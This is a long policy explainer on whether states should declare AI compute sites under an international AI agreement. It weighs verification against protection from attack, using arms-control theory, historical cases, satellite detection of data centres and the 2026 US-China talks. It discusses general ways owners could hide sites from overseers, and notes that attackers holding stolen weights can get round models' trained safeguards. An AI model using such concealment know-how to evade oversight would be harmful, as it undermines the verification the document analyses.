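# Declaring or concealing AI compute sites: oversight, secrecy and protection from attack

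## What is declared about an AI site, and who gets to know it?

An AI compute site is a building or campus that holds enough connected AI chips to train or run large AI models. Proposals for checking an international limit on advanced AI usually begin with a declaration, a formal statement in which a state or company tells an overseer which sites and assets it has and what they contain. The overseer can then compare the declaration with satellite pictures, power use and what it finds on its own visits. But a thief, a saboteur or an air force could use many of the same facts, and the strikes on data centres in 2026 made that worry concrete. A government may therefore accept a limit on AI but be reluctant to say where its chips are.

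Such a building can hold two very different assets, chips and model weights. Chips are physical, expensive and countable. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run it. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round the written rules of conduct that developers train their models to follow. A thief can steal weights by copying them, so the owner may never notice. Bombing the building would destroy the chips there but not copies of the weights held elsewhere.

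### Why overseers start from buildings

Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip now commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it managed 40% of that in real training, one chip would need nearly 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips could finish in about a month, provided that fast links let them exchange intermediate results throughout. Developers therefore house the chips together in a fixed building with a large power supply and a cooling plant.

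In Wasil and colleagues' scheme, an overseer would look for two violations: a data centre that the agreement forbids, and a forbidden training run, which could take place inside a legal data centre. States can do much to detect forbidden data centres from outside. They can use national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, to check an agreement without the other side's permission. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat of a large cluster, customs records can show a surge in chip imports, and insiders can disclose what they know. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan its visits.

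An overseer can check those observations against a declaration. A hot building that uses a lot of power and is missing from the declaration may be an undeclared site, meaning one that the agreement covers but its owner left out. Owners who want to cheat can conceal a site's existence, location or function through secrecy, camouflage, burial or decoys. Wasil and colleagues mention underground halls and cooling systems that pump heat into a large body of water. Dispersal, which means spreading equipment over many sites so that no single attack destroys most of it, is harder for an overseer to judge, because an honest owner who fears missiles also has a reason to do it.

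MIRI recommends tracking chips first and data centres second. Many data centres never train AI, and the supply chain for advanced chips is easier to secure because it has few bottlenecks to watch. Close monitoring of the largest sites also gives a cheater a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. This seems right, but it corrects the site-first approach more than it replaces it. Suppose that factories have shipped a million chips to a country whose declared sites hold 900,000. Finding the gap requires sales records, but it also requires a count of the chips at the declared sites.

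### Six levels of detail

An owner can disclose a site's existence, its address, its capacity and chip inventory, its internal layout, its guarding and network defences, or what it runs and stores there. Each item supports a different check, and an owner can disclose some while withholding others.

If a state declares only that its AI sites exist, an overseer can do little more than bookkeeping. For example, if the state declares four large sites without their locations, the overseer can compare that number with chip imports, but it would have to find five large sites on its own to prove that the state had lied. A cryptographic commitment would make the declaration more useful. The state computes a short code from its full list of addresses and hands over only the code. Nobody can read the addresses from the code, but when the state later reveals the list, the overseer can use the code to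 check that the list has not been changed.

An overseer that knows a site's address can point satellites at it, watch its power supply and send inspectors, with little warning if needed. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, whether or not the site was declared. If it was not declared, the inspecting side has to supply the address from its own intelligence.

Chips differ in speed, so declaring capacity requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, and it lets an owner with a mixture of chips declare a single total. On site, inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras, all of which MIRI considers feasible almost immediately with current technology. They could also check the total from outside. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating a site's computation from its energy use, though they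 warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. If each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that draws 100 megawatts could power about 71,000 of them, and inspectors would have reason to question a declaration of 40,000. A good inventory also covers network equipment, because most chips that run a finished model can also train one, but large-scale training needs very fast connections between chips.

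With a floor plan, inspectors can confirm that they have seen every hall, follow a cable that leads to a second building, and place cameras so that nobody can remove a rack unseen. But inspecting the racks may also expose trade secrets unrelated to the agreement. One compromise, usually called managed access, lets the host cover or withhold unrelated secrets while still showing compliance.

Details of guarding and network defences are the easiest to leave out of a declaration. An overseer needs them only if the agreement obliges the owner to protect something, such as model weights that both sides want to keep from third parties. MIRI counts a security audit among an inspector's tasks, but an overseer can check an agreement that only caps the number of chips without seeing guard rosters or firewall settings.

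What the owner runs and stores is the hardest item to verify, and it matters most for a limit on training. An inspector cannot tell what a rack is computing by looking at it. Wasil and colleagues think that site inspections could expose a forbidden training run only if the chips keep some kind of activity log. MIRI adds that an overseer could re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, or infer the type of work from power draw and network traffic. Attestation, signed evidence from a chip or device about what it is and what it runs, would allow similar checks remotely. MIRI cautions that current chip security would not hold against a well-resourced state.

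*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it describes combines special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate, mutually verified data centre that runs privacy-preserving computations. The overseer could then learn whether the work followed the rules without seeing the code or the weights.

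### Recipients and attackers

Information about an AI site could go to six kinds of recipient. A treaty body, or international inspectorate, needs enough detail to plan its visits. A rival state is harmed if the other side cheats, and it may not trust the inspectorate to catch the cheating. The national regulator enforces domestic law on the companies that own the sites. An accredited auditor, a private examiner approved by a government or treaty body, can look at a great deal and report very little of it. The local public has its own concerns, and WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) gives environmental damage and noise as reasons why American communities oppose data centres. Finally, the information could be published for everyone.

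Only named recipients may see a confidential declaration, under rules on storage, access and penalties. Those rules must account for information passing from one recipient to another. A foreign intelligence officer can read whatever a planning office posts for the neighbours, so the table below treats the local public and everyone else as one recipient. Similarly, information given to an inspectorate that employs citizens of its member states may reach rival states through those employees.

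The allocation in the table is an invented one, for a large training site under a confidential declaration. No treaty contains it.

| What the owner discloses | Public, neighbours included | Rival state | Treaty body | National regulator | Accredited auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Address | region only | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Capacity and chip inventory | no | total only | yes | yes | yes |
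| Internal layout | no | no | during visits | yes | during visits |
| Guarding and network defences | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| What the owner runs and stores | no | verdict only | verdict only | summary | logs, on site |

Negotiators would argue over who receives each piece of information. A rival state that receives the full chip inventory can calculate for itself how fast the other side could train a model. If it receives only a total, it has to rely on the treaty body's count. Neighbours will see a large building whatever the declaration contains, so the owner can withhold from them only confirmation of what it is for.

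Disclosure could help three kinds of attacker. A thief wants to copy the model's weights and will probably get in through the network or the staff. A saboteur wants to halt or spoil the work without an open attack, for instance by damaging the power supply or tampering with chips. An armed force wants to destroy the site and needs its coordinates. A site's address is very useful to a missile crew but of little use to a hacker, so anyone who warns that disclosure "helps attackers" needs to specify which attacker and which piece of information.

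An assessment of the risk of disclosure also has to specify how much attackers already knew, because the added risk is only the increase in the chance or harm of an attack that the disclosure causes. Suppose a site faces a 2% chance of attack each year if its owner keeps it secret and 2.5% if the owner declares it. The declaration adds half a percentage point, and the other two points come from owning the site.

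### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty in force appears to oblige a state to declare its AI compute sites to anyone abroad, though the evidence for this is indirect. Researchers on verification write about such duties as something states might agree to in future. In mid-November Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Some draft treaties include declaration duties, and some national rules require operators to report to their own governments, but neither gives one state a right to information from another.

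The nearest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue between the United States and China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first session. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes two written commitments that both governments made at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week. They established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither commitment involves sites, chip counts or inspections.

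The planned US-China incident channel raises a smaller version of the disclosure problem. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda, did not include site declarations among the three topics it considered realistic, which were a shared grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework with more countries in it.

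Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement after the talks mentioned this understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to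 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, and Beijing objected. Washington is evidently trying to control where the chips go through its own export rules, which need no declaration from China.

The dialogue's second round was due in the same month. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the second. The report was published before that date, so it cannot show whether the round took place or what came of it. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November, proposed that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system, which again concerns models rather than sites. Trump and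 Xi are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In the United States, the voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Such an auditor could in principle receive a site declaration, but the milestones concern the safety and behaviour of models, and none requires a company to say where its chips are.

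## Why does the same information help an inspector and an attacker?

Arms control negotiators faced the conflict between checking a site and protecting it long before AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls it the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals who both limited their arms would often end up with much the same balance of power for less money, yet they seldom agree to do so. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by opening every building to inspectors, so that fear alone cannot explain why agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that states avoid such inspections because the inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy in a war.

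### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, a host that may arm in secret and a monitor that watches it. In each period the host can try to arm at cost k, and it succeeds with probability λ. The monitor detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which rises if the host admits inspectors or reports information. A successful attempt becomes visible at once. A monitor that catches the host can withdraw its concessions under the deal, build up its own forces or attack.

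For the host to comply, cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is the host's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the new arms, V is its payoff if the monitor punishes it, and δ, a number below 1, discounts payoffs that arrive one period later. On the left, S is the surplus, or how much better off the two states together are with the deal than without it. The host risks its share of that surplus whenever its cheating could be detected. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the transparency requirement.

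The monitor must also prefer the deal to attacking, and what it learns from inspections may change its mind. Write A(τ) for what the monitor could expect from a conflict with a host that is open to degree τ, and X for what the host could expect if it shut the inspectors out and armed openly. The deal can last only if

1 + δA(τ) + X ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the total value of what the two states are dividing, at one unit per period, and the 1 on the left is the current period's unit. If openness raises A(τ) so far that the two states' alternatives add up to more than there is to share, no division can satisfy both of them. This security requirement sets a maximum for τ. If that maximum is below the level required for deterrence, no amount of inspection will support a deal, even though both states would gain from one.

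Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave the monitor no military advantage, some level of inspection would always support a deal, no matter how tempting cheating was. The difficulty therefore comes from what inspectors learn besides whether the host is complying. The trade-off also disappears if the monitor can see enough from outside, because the host then has nothing extra to reveal.

The model fits AI sites imperfectly. A host in the model can end its exposure by shutting the inspectors out, but an owner who has declared a building's address cannot take it back. The model also includes only two states, whereas the owner of an AI site has to worry about thieves and third countries that obtain the monitor's information. Coe and Vaynman also assume that the monitor never accuses an honest host. They say a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but a high rate would make deals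 harder to sustain. An overseer that guesses at training runs from power use would have to keep its rate of false alarms low.

A host's refusal to declare is poor evidence that it has a violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that a host without a deal stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

### Iraq after 1991

American officials drew the opposite conclusion about Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very intrusive inspections could have established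 whether Iraq had disarmed.

But the United States was also trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and a visit would have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office posed the same problem, since it was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In recordings the Americans later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

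Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in concluding that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. Iraq's leaders had also come to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, which gave them a reason to stop cooperating that was unrelated to spying. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, centres on the Iraqi leadership's uncertainty about how much to reveal.

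The international inspectorate in Iraq failed to keep spies out, which still matters for AI because many proposals rely on such a body. In principle, it could see everything and report only whether the host complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off, provided that both sides trust the body to report violations and keep out the other side's spies.

### Deals that avoided the problem

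States have sometimes avoided the trade-off by limiting things they could count from outside. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could easily see them. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A state that has fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe might refuse an inventory for the same reason.

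Coe and Vaynman also cite the Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 as evidence that intrusive inspection could work. Keiger (2006) is less favourable, arguing that the inspectors in Germany, like those in Iraq, were hampered above all by having no independent intelligence. He notes that both inspection regimes lasted barely seven years.

In other cases, negotiators made inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors could visit any Soviet missile facility at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits at its own plants. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with a narrower arrangement. The Americans proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The nuclear deal with Iran provided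 for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for a future air strike.

### How AI data centres compare

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI training. It uses two variables from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a prohibited use from a permitted one. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who look closely will see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

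Nuclear fuel plants score low on both distinguishability and integration. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but few other military or commercial secrets are kept there and most states accept the visits. Warships score high on both, and states have usually monitored them from a distance. The worst combination is low distinguishability with high integration. Satellites had this combination by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it, and armies, shipping companies and surveyors all depended on equipment in orbit. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time.

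AI software belongs in the same group as satellites, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code. A data centre is easier to deal with, but how much easier depends on what the agreement limits. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count if the agreement caps their number, but distinguishability is low if it limits training, because the same racks can train a model, serve customers or analyse military intelligence.

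Some sites mix civilian and military work more than others. A company may use one campus only to train its own models, while another campus rents chips to thousands of customers, including an army. Daley warns that a monitor checking a training run on a shared campus could also learn which facilities support national security work, where the bottlenecks are and how fast the state could mobilise its computing power. The trade-off between oversight and secrecy should therefore be mildest when inspectors count chips at a single-purpose site and most severe when they check a limit on training at a shared one. Owners could reduce the risk by moving military work elsewhere before inspections begin.

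### A worked example

Suppose a state is deciding how much to declare about one site. The figures here are invented and cover a single year. The state gains 10 from cheating whether or not the inspectors notice, and loses 40 if they do, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 10/40, or 25%. The agreement is worth 8 to the state and it would lose 200 in an attack on the site, so it will accept an added attack risk of at most 8/200, or 4%.

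| What the state declares | Chance of detection | Net gain from cheating | Added attack risk | Expected loss from attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 10% | +6 | 1% | 2 | too weak to deter cheating |
| Address and chip inventory | 30% | −2 | 2% | 4 | both sides can accept |
| Full layout | 50% | −10 | 8% | 16 | the state refuses |

The middle option works only because the gain from cheating is modest. If that gain rose to 16, the inspectors would need a 40% chance of detecting it. Only the full layout would give them that chance, and the state would refuse to hand it over, so the two sides would have no deal even though both wanted one.

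Suppose that confidentiality rules cut the risk from the full layout to 3%. The expected loss falls to 6, less than the agreement is worth, so the deal becomes possible even with the higher temptation. With the original temptation of 10, the state would still prefer to declare only the address and inventory, because it would keep 4 of the agreement's value instead of 2. Confidentiality therefore matters most when a less revealing check is not good enough.

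The result is different if every serious attacker already knows the address. If the risks simply add up, declaring the address then adds no risk, while the inventory carries 1% and the full layout 7%. The state loses nothing by declaring the address, but the address is still too weak on its own. Declaring the inventory now means a smaller loss than before. Declaring the full layout still means a loss of 14, so the state still refuses. The argument that "everyone knows where it is anyway" therefore supports declaring an address but not a floor plan.

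Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, reaches a similar conclusion about military bases. A list of base locations is also a list of targets, and when inspectors need the same fact that an attacker wants, no procedure can separate the two uses. But if satellite pictures already show a base, declaring its location creates no new vulnerability.

In a real negotiation, politics would help to set the 25% threshold. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than a seismologist's estimate. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise demand a higher chance of detection until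 inspectors could achieve it only with the full layout.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. He assumes that both governments value the warning. A government that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join.

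Daley argues that attempts to improve monitoring can backfire even between willing governments. The monitor's analysts could learn a lot from apparently harmless reports. Repeated statements that a laboratory stayed below the limit might show how often it runs experiments, and records of chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is. The monitor can also store the data and analyse it years later with better software. A host that fears this will hand over less, which leaves the monitor less certain and more inclined to demand further access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

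In the worked example, suppose that new analytical software raises the chance of detecting cheating from the inventory to 40%, but also reveals enough to raise the added attack risk to 5%. The expected loss is now 10, so the state withdraws the inventory, leaving only the address, which is not enough to deter cheating. The monitor could promise not to use the software, but the host could not check that it had kept the promise.

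Other improvements have the opposite effect. If better satellites raised the chance of detection from the address alone to 30%, with no change in the attack risk, the state would no longer need to declare its inventory. Daley's claim therefore holds for tools that extract more from what the host hands over, but not for tools that collect more from outside. Vaynman makes a similar distinction. She expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI analysis to make them less likely, partly because a monitor would have to reveal how its own secret systems work to reassure the host.

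Daley's proposed remedy is filterability, which means that an overseer can learn whether the host is complying separately from other information about the site, and the host can check what the overseer collected, kept and passed on. This extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control. A host can confiscate a human inspector's notes but cannot establish what the inspector remembers. If the site uses a fixed camera instead, the two sides can agree on its field of view and resolution beforehand. Cryptographic methods may eventually provide a stronger separation, but Daley admits that nobody yet knows whether filterability would survive an attack by a state.

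### Why the rule from computer security does not fit a building

Computer security specialists might object to this secrecy. They have long held that a system should stay safe even when an attacker knows its design. By that standard, an owner should be able to publish everything about an AI site except the passwords.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compared the principle of "no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" and thought both were often wrong. He judged disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. Disclosure mainly helps defenders in what he called the open source paradigm, and mainly helps attackers in the military paradigm. It helps both under information sharing, and makes little difference to either when the information is already in the public domain.

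Software often belongs in the open source category because outside programmers can find its flaws and its developers can then repair every copy. Secrecy would not last long anyway. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) identifies how much an attacker learns from each attack as one variable in Swire's model. Someone attacking a popular program can easily try thousands of times and learn a little from each failure. An air force, by contrast, may need to hit a data centre only once. Publishing the address does not bring in volunteers who can make the building harder to hit, and the owner cannot change the address the way a developer patches a program.

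Publishing the location of a hidden site falls under the military paradigm, while publishing one that everyone can already find is closer to the public domain. A confidential declaration resembles information sharing, since it helps the overseer but could also help an attacker if it leaked. Which category applies depends on who the attacker is. Shostack + Friends Blog points out that information can circulate in restricted and underground markets as well as in public. A foreign intelligence service may have known an address for years before the owner publishes it and a small armed group learns it.

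Swire saw no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, disagreed, pointing out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. An AI site needs both kinds of security. The encryption and access controls that protect its model weights should withstand an attacker who knows how they work, and publishing their design might help outsiders find mistakes. But the chips sit in a building that the owner cannot move, and encryption cannot protect them from a warhead.

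## Can a large AI site be hidden at all?

Leaving an AI site's address out of a declaration protects it only if attackers cannot find it some other way, and they usually can find the largest sites. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts takes about two years to build in open view, and it leaves a trail of permits, invoices and former employees who know where it is. Smaller sites leave fainter traces of the same kinds, and below some size they blend in with ordinary buildings. Published estimates of that size are mostly informed guesses.

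### What gives a site away

Construction is the easiest stage to watch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a planned 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, using images that anyone can download. An image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites showed the outline of the site on 14 October 2024, the day before the developer announced the project, even though each pixel covers ten metres of ground. The following April the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that even the foundations were unfinished.

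Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so observers get many chances to notice one. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Burying the hall hides the roof, but satellites can also see the excavation. Wasil and colleagues mention a group that used commercial pictures to spot new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Moving chips into an existing building is a better disguise, because there may be no construction to photograph.

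A finished site can be recognised by its equipment. The research group Epoch AI maps large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution picture costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. A newspaper, a rival company or an armed group could afford one.

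Cooling equipment is probably the hardest of the three to hide, since nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives cooling equipment as a key reason outsiders can discover large sites. Thermal satellites can add evidence that the equipment is running. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality team, used Landsat 8 to show that a data centre in Atlanta was warmer than its surroundings. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas and claimed that it revealed activity inside. In both cases, though, the analysts already knew where to look.

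An owner can weaken the heat signal without eliminating it. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as racks draw more power. An underground hall still has to release its heat somewhere, while a hall inside a steelworks could hide its heat among that of the furnaces. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that a cheating state is less likely to build under water than to build underground or disguise a site on land.

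Anyone driving past can see overhead power lines and most substations, and some utilities publish further details. In 2024 the Memphis utility released a marked-up satellite picture of two substations for Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, and gave their capacities. An intelligence service might also obtain a grid operator's records and look for a large load with no obvious explanation. Burying a data centre does little to hide its power supply, since it still needs a cable or its own generators. Sharing a site does more to hide it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an owner could put a data centre inside a power plant, where outsiders would struggle to separate its consumption from the plant's own.

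In the United States, data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators. The applications are often online and can include the address, the owner and blueprints. But a government can hide this sign more easily than any other, by not publishing the documents. Permits also don't always match what is on site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although the company had been offered permits for 15.

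Burying a site does not hide the purchase of its chips. Sellers know their direct customers, and the sellers' governments can demand the records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A searcher must still find the buildings, and a buyer can use shell companies or older chips to stay out of the records. An owner also has to buy chillers, generators and network switches, and the suppliers may notice where the equipment is going.

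Finally, people who know about the site can reveal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that developers had named for three prominent models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. An intelligence service can recruit such people, even though the public rarely hears from them. Burying a site requires more contractors, and if the site shares premises, landlords and other tenants may notice something odd.

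### What outsiders have already mapped

In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centres. Together their computers could draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site by power, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves the AI company Anthropic, draws 1,037 megawatts.

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They then count a site's cooling units, measure the fans, and estimate cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They divide that capacity by an overhead factor to get the power available to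 the computers, and use records of which chips the owner has been buying to get a rough chip count. At one Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

Most of the estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates available for comparison. But the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. They once mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated that a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts.

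These errors matter much more to an inspector than to an attacker, who can target a missile with coordinates from the satellite image. If Epoch AI estimates a site's power at 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140, so an owner could leave a fifth of its chips out of a declaration and a satellite analyst might not notice.

Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, so owners have not necessarily hidden the rest.

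The map also cannot show how well searchers would find a site that its owner was trying to hide, because many of the owners had announced their projects, applied for permits or drawn press coverage. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could always identify even a very large data centre in ordinary satellite images without already knowing where it was. Intelligence services also have better satellites, intercepted messages and informants, but they do not publish their success rates.

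### How small is small enough?

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The notes to the draft estimate how easily others could find AI compute sites of different sizes. These estimates are judgements, and the notes describe no trial search and give no margin of error.

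The table converts the sizes to power, again assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The comparisons in the last column are rough.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Judgement in the notes | Power | Ordinary load of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | hard to hide | 140 MW | smelter making 90,000 tonnes of aluminium a year |
| 10,000 | probably findable | 14 MW | cement works making 1.2 million tonnes a year |
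| 1,000 | unclear | 1.4 MW | hospital |
| under 100 | difficult to find | under 0.14 MW | large supermarket |

The power figures make the judgements about the largest and smallest sites plausible. Few customers on any grid draw 140 megawatts, and those that do usually have an obvious reason. An aluminium smelter receives raw material and ships metal, so a building that used as much power and shipped nothing would stand out. An investigator looking for a 0.14-megawatt load would have to check every supermarket-sized building in the country.

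It is less certain whether sites in the middle of the range can be hidden. For sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, the notes refer to detection by intelligence services, not the general public. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a similar limit, saying that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. They estimate that it would need about 6 megawatts, similar to the demand of 5,500 American homes. They also estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a suspicious building would often turn out to be an ordinary data centre.

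More efficient chips will make sites of a given computing capacity harder to find, because those sites will need less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts. Adding a fifth for cooling and other overheads gives 1.43 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, close to the figure in the table. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in late 2028, or about 0.52 kilowatts each with the same overheads. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then draw about 5 megawatts, well below the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. A treaty that defined "large" by computing capacity would therefore cover sites that became harder to see each year.

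### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a supplementary tool, along with open-source research, inspections of suspected sites, records from data centre suppliers, and checks of building designs. The design checks follow the practice of nuclear inspectors, who visit a facility during construction to check for hidden rooms. These checks would expose an undeclared hall inside a declared campus, but they cannot reveal a campus that was never declared. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get round each of these methods.

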